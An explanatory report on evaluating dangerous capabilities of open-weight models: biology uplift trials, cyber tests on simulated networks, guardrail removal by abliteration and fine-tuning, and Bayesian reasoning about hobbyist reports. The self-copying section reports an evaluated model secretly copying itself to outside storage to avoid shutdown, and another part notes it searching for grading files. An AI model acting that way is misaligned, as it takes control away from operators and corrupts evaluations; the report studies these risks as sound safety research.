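A hobbyist can remove a model's guardrails and ask it a few dozen alarming questions in an evening. That shows whether the model will answer them. To find out how much danger the model adds, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can, tell good answers from bad ones, and compare the results with what people can do without it. Professional teams do this with paid specialists, unpublished questions and a lot of computing power, and their results are still hard to interpret.

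### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained two versions of the larger model to be more dangerous, one in biology and one in hacking, and tested them. At the time, developers usually estimated the possible harms of an open model by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests.

They relied on four main biology tests and compared the results with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

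| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Within the margin of error of all three |
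| TroubleshootingBench | Work out why an experiment failed | 80th percentile of 12 specialists | Clearly ahead |

Measuring these hazards can take a lot of expert labour. For TroubleshootingBench, specialists with doctorates wrote out more than 100 protocols that they had used themselves and that could not be found online, and the team kept the best 52. Another 12 specialists then answered the benchmark's questions to set the human baseline.

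The trained model was good at written biology questions but couldn't match experts at debugging protocols, even though the team had trained it for that task. It beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests, on which the trained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

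The team compared gpt-oss with other open models but gave only gpt-oss the dangerous training. The others would probably have improved with it too, so the study likely overstates gpt-oss's lead. This supports the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a system to recover a hidden piece of text. After training, scores on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version did worse than o3. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, dropped promising approaches and guessed. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need about 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of the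 professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would be hard to hide.

The biology and hacking results both contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. But the team warned that its training data was limited and its tools were simple, so a determined attacker might do better. The team also didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

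### From written questions to the laboratory

Biology tests range from written questions to experiments in a real laboratory. Tests that come closer to what an attacker would have to do take longer, and fewer people can take part in them.

Open models already do very well on the written questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, reports tests of 13 open models on SecureBio's questions, including a set of 100 about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on this set. According to SecureBio, the median expert scored below 31% on questions in their own field.

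Other tests give the model software tools and a longer task. In one, the model tries to disguise DNA sequences so that they pass the screening suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Beam averaged 27.9% on this test, but 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. A user who can recognise the best attempt would therefore get much more from the model than one who can't.

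None of this measures uplift, because measuring it requires human participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), biology novices worked through eight sets of written and computer-based tasks. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

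Writing an attack plan is harder than answering questions, and the evidence that models help with it is weaker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights with 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology. Some planned an imaginary attack using only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

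The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new plans and revised plans. Biology didn't meet this standard; only radiological weapons did. But the standard is strict, because a model that helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would fail it, even though a real attacker might need only the first kind of help. The experts also judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the biology plans it had contributed to.

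Reflection AI ran a much smaller planning exercise before releasing Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group averaged 0.4. Nearly everyone scored zero, though, and without one person who scored 56, the Kimi group would have averaged about 1.

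The exercise had no comparison group working without a model, so it can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift. It is only weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic evidence. In this randomised trial, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025, working on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

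Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). More people with models succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but chance could explain the difference. People with models also tended to get further through the individual steps, even when they didn't finish.

This contrasts sharply with how well the same generation of models did on written tests. According to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's researchers, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the laboratory, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice was unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

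The trial is still weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so they might have lowered novices' success rate or more than doubled it.

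Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have got more help.

### Attacks on simulated networks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on the hacking abilities of two of the strongest open models at the time, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

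The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally require at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A second test, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months before it. AISI therefore puts leading open models four to seven months behind comparable closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the results on the separate tasks because it has only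 a few such networks.

Kimi K3 soon got further. In a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

A year earlier, gpt-oss hadn't completed any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but anyone relying on the 2025 study would probably underestimate what open models can now do. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. They noted that the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software that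 runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is to run any code the attacker chooses. The most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

A hobbyist could afford to run the models for similar work. AISI estimates that one long attempt on the simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Building a realistic network takes far more skill, but the Chrome test is public, and so is a collection of 285 hacking challenges that the American institute uses. A capable amateur could run either one and publish the results.

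### Long tasks and self-copying

To cause serious harm without human direction, a system would have to keep working towards a goal for a long time. Testers measure this with a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, so testers first have to time people doing the tasks.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks had risen from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40%. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. These figures measure an ability that a model would need to cause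 harm autonomously, but a model that can program for hours won't necessarily try to escape human control.

A test of self-copying has to measure ability and willingness separately. To test ability, researchers would need a fully sealed network where the model could obtain computing power, install a copy of itself and keep the copy running. An open-weight model could download its own weights instead of stealing them, but it would still need somewhere to run, and the largest models need expensive hardware.

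To test willingness, Reflection AI gave Beam ordinary jobs in 16 invented scenarios, each with an opportunity to weaken a control that the job didn't require it to touch. It ran each scenario 20 times, and another AI model simulated all the tools and graded what Beam did. Beam never resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight of its work. But in the three scenarios about continuing to run without permission, it committed a clear violation in about 30% of the valid runs.

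All of those violations came from the same scenario, so Beam probably broke the rules in most of its runs there. It learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, began copying itself to an outside workspace so the copy could finish it, and told nobody. It usually acknowledged in its reasoning that this wasn't allowed.

Reflection AI rated the risk of losing control of Beam as "Limited", its lowest concern in this area, partly because the model's behavior seemed aimed at finishing the task rather than at self-preservation. The distinction may help predict how Beam behaves elsewhere, but an operator would have lost control of the copy either way. Because the workspace was imaginary, the test can't establish whether Beam could have copied itself past real security. Low scores aren't always reassuring either, since several other models scored zero in the same scenario because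 they did not detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

Unlike controlled tests, hobbyists' reports of misbehaving agents involve real email accounts and real servers, but nobody repeats the same situation 20 times to find out how often the agent misbehaves. In a study still under way, Reflection AI is trying to combine real conditions with controlled testing by having Beam run a vending business in its New York office, with spending caps and human approval for bank transfers.

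### Who tests open models?

Developers vary greatly in what they test and report. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a small open-weight coding model on hacking, chemistry and biology, and compares it with three other open models. The model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges, one fewer than gpt-oss, and didn't fully break into any of ten practice machines.

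Unlike OpenAI, Meta didn't retrain its model to be dangerous. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That assumption looks weak because free software can remove a model's refusals with one command. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge in general terms instead of trying to solve it, possibly because of their safety training, so a retrained version might have tried. Meta says it plans to include this kind of retraining in later assessments.

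Z.ai published results for GLM-5.2's coding ability, but none for hacking, safeguards or resistance to attacks that take over an agent. CAISI, the American institute, pointed this out in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and supplied its own results for all three. Reflection AI has published biology scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot alongside Beam's. It competes with all three companies and had an interest in showing that Beam added nothing new, although anyone with access to SecureBio's questions could check the scores. Private security firms also examine open models. Mindgard, for example, published a report on Moonshot's Kimi models in September 2026.

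Government institutes test models independently, and they sometimes report before the weights are released. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on July 23, 2026, a week after the model became available and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. A warning then could still have influenced the release.

The institutes' tests also show the weakness of simple refusal counts. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits as a technical task, without stating a malicious purpose. A leaderboard that used only openly malicious requests would make the model look much more cautious than it is.

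These government reports cover biology less thoroughly than hacking. AISI's comparison covers only hacking. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, covered hacking, software, scientific knowledge and mathematics. For GLM-5.2, CAISI checked whether the model would answer sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The published evidence on what open models can do in dangerous areas of biology therefore comes largely from their developers. Biology also seems to be the hazard that hobbyists test least.

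### Why expert results can mislead

A small number of specialists do much of this work. The assessments by OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI all use SecureBio's tests, as does the study of novices doing written and computer-based tasks. Nemesys Insights helped run Amazon's study and built the scoring system for Reflection AI's influenza exercise. Using the same tests makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in one could mislead several developers at once. Finding enough participants is also hard. Amazon's team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants across four types of weapon.

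Expert tests can overstate or understate a hazard. High scores on written questions overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory, and success on an undefended network overstates what a model could do to a well-protected company. But testers may also fail to bring out a model's best performance. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. During some of the biology tasks, Beam searched its workspace for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers, though it found nothing useful.

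Much of the material stays private, often for good reason, since detailed answers about pathogens could help an attacker. Reflection AI left several important items out of its influenza scoring system so that the list itself wouldn't be dangerous. But outsiders have to trust results they can't reproduce. Gupta and colleagues don't name the model Amazon tested, and AISI has released only a summary of how far open models lagged in its internal tests from 2025.

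Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Hong and colleagues started theirs in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model that came out months after the trial ended. So within a year of the trial's start, anyone could download a stronger model than the ones tested. Reflection AI's own laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

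## Which hobbyist findings carry over to catastrophic risk?

Hobbyists' findings can show whether an open-weight model's guardrails work, but they show hardly anything about what the model can do without them. For example, if a hobbyist gets a model to write an explicit sex scene that its developer trained it to refuse, the same weakness might also let through a request for help with a pathogen. The scene is no evidence, though, that the model could give useful help with one.

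People can cheaply remove an open model's guardrails, and of the hobbyists' findings, this one carries over best to catastrophic risk. Hobbyists have published thousands of uncensored models, and researchers have since measured how readily such models comply with harmful requests.

### How often uncensored models comply

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, put unsafe requests to 20 altered models from Hugging Face and to five ordinary ones. In the preprint, the altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, and the ordinary models with 18.8%. In the journal article, published a month later, the rates are 80.0% and 19.2%. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* repeats the 74.1% figure.

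The preprint and the journal article used different AI models to judge whether each answer complied, which probably explains at least part of the difference. For the journal article, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared five possible judges with those labels. The preprint's judge agreed with the labels on whether a model had complied 89.0% of the time, and GPT-5, which replaced it, agreed 99.7% of the time. The later figures are therefore better, although they rest on one person's view of what counts as compliance. Vague answers counted, and so did detailed answers that were incorrect.

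Size made little difference. An altered model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, ranked sixth of the 20 and beat many larger ones. The unaltered models varied too. One, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests before anyone had tried to uncensor it.

The journal article counts many kinds of request as unsafe. Nearly half test compliance with Chinese regulations, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A few concern hacking, including two about breaking into government databases. None asks for sexual content or concerns biological weapons. The study therefore can't show whether a model that will write erotica will also help with weapons, and the 80% figure isn't the rate at which uncensored models would agree to help with a mass-casualty attack.

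The paper comes closest to that comparison in its results by category. Compliance with "harmful instructions" rose from practically zero to more than 75%, but that category had only three requests: a recipe for methamphetamine, an email urging someone to harm themselves, and a script for defrauding elderly people. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or discriminatory content. Sokhansanj suggests this may be because people who uncensor models care less about that subject. The categories are too small to rank precisely, but uncensoring evidently doesn't increase compliance equally on every subject.

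### What happens to dangerous knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI studied weapons risks directly in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They tested Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They tested each model before and after removing its guardrails by abliteration or a short round of extra training.

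To measure compliance, the team asked 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. One AI model wrote the questions, and another classified each answer as compliant or not. To measure knowledge, the team used WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which are mostly harmless in themselves. It recorded which answer the tested model gave the highest probability, so a refusal couldn't lower the score.

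The table gives percentages before and after removal.

| Model | Complied, biology | Knowledge, biology | Complied, cyberattack | Knowledge, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 → 67 | 57 → 56 | 3 → 71 | 36 → 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 → 98 | 73 → 74 | 1 → 98 | 46 → 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 → 99 | 82 → 82 | 12 → 100 | 57 → 58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 → 80 | 85 → 85 | 5 → 87 | 62 → 62 |
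| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 → 99 | 75 → 74 | 21 → 100 | 53 → 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21 → 98 | 84 → 84 | 21 → 99 | 63 → 64 |

The later figures are for abliterated models, except for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which the team could alter only by extra training.

Removing the guardrails greatly increased compliance but hardly changed the models' knowledge, so users gained access only to what a model had already learned. The models also rank differently on compliance and knowledge. The altered 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with more biology requests than the altered 405-billion-parameter one, but scored 11 points lower on biology knowledge.

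The smallest Qwen model, which isn't in the table, is an even clearer case. As its developer released it, the model complied with 74% of the biology requests but showed little sign of being able to help with them. Its biology score was 51%, only five points above the 46% that a separate study of the same test found one can get by always choosing the longest answer.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by knowledge to get a score they call "effective dangerous capabilities". As released, the 8-billion and 405-billion Llama models both score close to zero in biology because they refuse nearly everything. After the same kind of extra training, they score about 0.53 and 0.68. The team calls the difference between the original and altered models the safety gap. It grows with model size, and a developer who tests only the version with guardrails will miss that growth.

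But the multiplication is rough because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless multiple-choice ones, and nobody graded the dangerous answers for correctness. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate what the models can do. They also studied only two model families, both from 2024 and much weaker than the open models people can download now.

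Removing a model's refusals can also make its ordinary answers worse. On harmless trivia questions, the quality score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 93% to 70% after the extra training, while the abliterated version scored 92%. The multiple-choice scores showed no such loss. Two uncensored copies of one model can therefore refuse about equally often and score about the same on a knowledge test, but differ in how useful their written answers are.

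### Models that never learned the material

If removal only exposes knowledge a model already has, a developer could try to give the model less of that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text that an automatic filter had cleared of documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Even the most computationally demanding version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

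This team found that models could raise their WMDP scores by picking the longest answer, so it built two harder versions of the biology test. The first drops questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and the second presents each choice to the model separately.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
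| Biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on either biology test, so the filtered model did no better than chance on the second. It lost very little performance elsewhere.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning it throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. None of these models had been trained to act as a chatbot, so they had no ordinary guardrails to remove. But the result implies that uncensoring a filtered model would make it willing to talk about biological threats without making it knowledgeable about them.

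A serious gap in filtering is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, so a model connected to a search engine could look up some of what it never learned. An additional safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both extra training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could also read the source without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

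It is also unclear how far the results extend. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were small and fairly weak even without filtering, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. The team didn't test filtering out knowledge useful for cyberattacks, which may be much harder because programming well requires a lot of knowledge about how software fails.

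The result most relevant to hobbyists' tests comes from other researchers, who filtered toxic text out of training data and found that their models didn't consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or going along with a request. If they are right, a hobbyist could get a filtered model to swear while its knowledge of biology stayed poor. The hobbyist couldn't tell from the swearing alone how much biology the model knew.

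Hobbyists can't easily look up which kind of model they have, either. By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the results.

### From erotica to weapons

How much a success on erotica says about weapons depends on how the hobbyist achieved it.

A hobbyist's finding is a real warning if it came from altering the model's weights. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, abliteration alone removed nearly all refusals across subjects. The abliterated 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 98% of requests about biology, 99% about chemistry and 98% about cyberattacks. That may not be surprising, since abliteration targets refusal in general. A second experiment was more surprising because the team trained models further on examples that contained only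 safe answers, many of them polite refusals. The original Llama went from refusing practically every biological weapons request to complying with 74% of them after training on 50 examples, and 86% after training on 1,000. A hobbyist who trains a model on romance novels might similarly weaken its refusals about pathogens without intending to or ever finding out, although the team didn't test that case.

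Research on what happens inside models gives this some support. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts how researchers first traced refusal to the single internal pattern that abliteration suppresses, then found many such patterns. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal in Google's Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers kept a request's subject but changed the reason for refusing it, the internal patterns mainly followed the reason, though not in every case. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), strengthening any of eleven such patterns makes a model refuse about equally often, but the way it refuses differs more.

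That looks like one shared mechanism with several styles of refusal. But strengthening a pattern only tests what makes a model refuse more, and removing one kind of refusal may not remove the others. The trigger for refusal also varies by model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusals followed the harmfulness of a request in two of four models and broader moral content in a third, while the fourth was unclear. Results on erotica requests are probably a better guide to results on weapons requests in a model that reacts to anything morally charged than in one that reacts specifically to harm.

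A persuasive prompt that works without any change to the weights is a much weaker warning, because developers may guard some subjects more heavily than others. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports that a reference model gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of test items about sex-related crimes and 0.3% of those about indiscriminate weapons. These figures come from one model in early 2024 and cover sex crimes rather than erotica, and the weapons items may also have been easier to recognise as dangerous. Still, with a tenfold difference between subjects, success on the less guarded one is poor evidence about the other.

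Some models write erotica because their developers allow it, not because their guardrails failed. A developer may have decided that adults can write what they like and trained the model to refuse only requests about weapons. A hobbyist who calls such a model "uncensored" after it writes erotica has seen it behave as the developer intended.

The reverse inference, from a refusal on a mild subject to safety on a dangerous one, is less reliable. Sokhansanj's altered models still refused to produce biased content comparatively often, even though they complied with most of the harmful instructions. Testing them only on bias would have overestimated how many of their guardrails remained.

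Users of an open model can run it without any external filter, so a separate defence against weapons misuse has to be in the weights. Filtering the training data is one such defence, and tests of erotica can't detect it.

None of these findings carries over well to autonomous action, which doesn't have to begin with a request the model should refuse. Neither Sokhansanj nor Dombrowski and colleagues tested agents.

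If hobbyists remove a model's refusals within days of its release, the developer should assume that the refusals about weapons are gone too, and should test its next model with refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer can't predict the results of those tests from the hobbyists' success.

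## When does a crowd's silence count as evidence of safety?

Hobbyists post constantly about open-weight models, and hardly any report that a model gives real help with a biological weapon. Whether that should reassure a developer considering its next release depends on how likely a public report would have been if the help were real.

Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* gives an everyday example of this reasoning. A sports fan who fears that a team will trade its star player can reasonably infer from the lack of news that it hasn't happened yet. But when Goldberg told a friend that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, the friend denied it, saying he would have heard about it. The fall was real but had received little coverage.

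Stephens (2011) works out when a lack of evidence for something counts as evidence against it, in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. Checking the snow around a cabin and finding no bear tracks is evidence that no bear has visited, because tracks are more likely with a bear than without one. The lack of observed tracks isn't evidence if a friend staying in the cabin covers up every track, or if nobody checks. Stephens applies the same rule to drugs. If nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reports isn't even slight evidence that it has none.

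### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The new odds equal the old odds times the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

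Here the claim is that a model has a particular hazard, and the evidence is that nobody has publicly reported it. Let d be the chance that someone would have reported the hazard by now if it were real. Then the chance of silence is 1 − d if the hazard is real. If it isn't real, and nobody raises false alarms, silence is certain. So:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d)

Silence nearly rules the hazard out if d is close to 1 and changes nothing if d is zero. Occasional false alarms don't alter this result if they are equally likely whether or not the hazard is real, because they make silence less likely by the same proportion in both cases.

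A hazard becomes public only if someone looks for it, recognises it and reports it, so d is the product of three chances:

d = chance that someone looks × chance that they recognise it × chance that they report it

Each chance is conditional on the previous step. For example, the third is the chance that people who have recognised a hazard will tell the public.

### Two illustrations

The numbers below are made up to show how the arithmetic works. The hazard in the first case is that a model will write sexual content its developer tried to block, and in the second that it will give real help with a biological weapon. Both hazards start with a probability of 20%.

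| | Sexual content | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| They recognise it | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| They report it | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| d | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| Probability after silence | 2.6% | 19.9% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have the hazard. If the hazard is sexual content, hobbyists would expose about 179 of the 200. The other 21 would be among the 821 models with no reports, so 2.6% of those models would be hazardous. If the hazard is biological, hobbyists would expose about one. Nearly all of the 200 would still be among the models with no reports, so choosing one of those models would carry almost the same 20% risk as choosing from all 1,000.

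### Which factor matters most

Improving any single factor in the biology case makes surprisingly little difference.

| Change to the biology case | d | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 19.9% |
| Someone is certain to report | 0.02 | 19.7% |
| Someone is certain to look | 0.03 | 19.5% |
| Someone is certain to recognise it | 0.06 | 19.0% |
| Certain to look and report | 0.1 | 18.4% |
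| Certain to recognise and report | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| Certain to look and recognise | 0.3 | 14.9% |
| All three chances are 0.9 | 0.73 | 6.3% |

Improving recognition would help most here because it starts lowest. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 would make d ten times as large, while a prize that guaranteed someone would look would make d only five times as large. But d is the product of the three factors, so it can't exceed the lowest of them. For silence to bring the probability below 5%, the three would have to average about 0.92. One low factor can also weaken otherwise strong evidence. If people who noticed the sexual content reported it only 30% of the time, silence would lower the probability to 15.2% instead of 2.6%.

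Nobody has measured these factors for hobbyists and biology, but an experiment with programmers separates looking for a problem from recognising it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code with two planted security flaws. One was that the code wrote users' private information to an error log. The other was that it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

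Of the 33 reviewers who got no special instructions, one found the logging flaw (3%) and seven found the password flaw (21%). Of the 41 told to focus on security, 19 found the logging flaw (46%) and 25 found the password flaw (61%). So most of the reviewers who missed the flaws without instructions probably weren't looking for them. But 16 of the 41 missed the password flaw despite the instruction, and the usual explanation was that they lacked the knowledge or experience. Other reviewers, who got a security checklist as well as the instruction, didn't do significantly better.

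Most of these people reviewed code for a living. An amateur judging answers about pathogens would probably do worse.

### Why more people may not help

The illustrations treat the crowd as if it were one person, but r/LocalLLaMA and similar forums have a great many members. If each examiner has a chance p of finding and reporting a hazard, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n examiners does so is:

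1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that at least one examiner finds a flaw rises quickly with the number of examiners. If each independently has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance is 63% with a hundred examiners and nearly 100% with a thousand. The argument that many examiners will find serious flaws relies on this growth.

The formula fails when examiners all miss a hazard for the same reason. If nobody in the crowd can distinguish a working laboratory procedure from a plausible but useless one, a thousand examiners are no more likely to recognize the hazard than one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the crowd has the expertise a hazard calls for. If it does, each member has a 1% chance (p) of reporting the hazard. If it doesn't, nobody will report it. The chance of at least one report from n members is then 0.1 × [1 − (1 − p)^n].

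| Examiners | Chance of a report if independent | Chance of a report with a shared lack of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the chance stops rising at 10% however many people join. If the probability of a hazard starts at 20%, the silence of a million such examiners lowers it only to 18.4%. Hobbyists may share other limits. They often copy one another's test questions, run the same compressed versions of a model and worry about the same laws.

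### The rule of three

If n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and stated it for samples of more than 30 patients.

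The rule follows from the same arithmetic as before. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n. The rate is therefore probably below 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and below 0.1% after 3,000.

If hobbyists send a model 3,000 requests and never get a dangerous answer, the rule of three puts the rate of dangerous answers below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for requests like the ones they sent. When 2,997 of those requests were for stories and three were about pathogens, only three trials are relevant to pathogen risk. A model that gave dangerous help with 60% of pathogen requests would still pass all three about 6% of the time. The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure, but they will count a dangerous answer as safe if they mistake it for nonsense.

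Even with relevant requests and competent judges, the limit can be less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can keep trying. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers made has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also search for wording that works rather than choosing requests at random, and they can retrain an open-weight model.

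The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as the likely rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when people put them into further calculations. A model that passed 100 relevant tests has an upper limit of 3%, and one that passed 3,000 has a limit of 0.1%. Treating these limits as the actual risks would make the first model seem 30 times more dangerous, when the only known difference is how much testing each has had. The paper recommends starting from everything already known about the event, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For a new open-weight model, that would include how similar models did in expert tests and whether the developer filtered the training data.

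### Many eyes in open-source software

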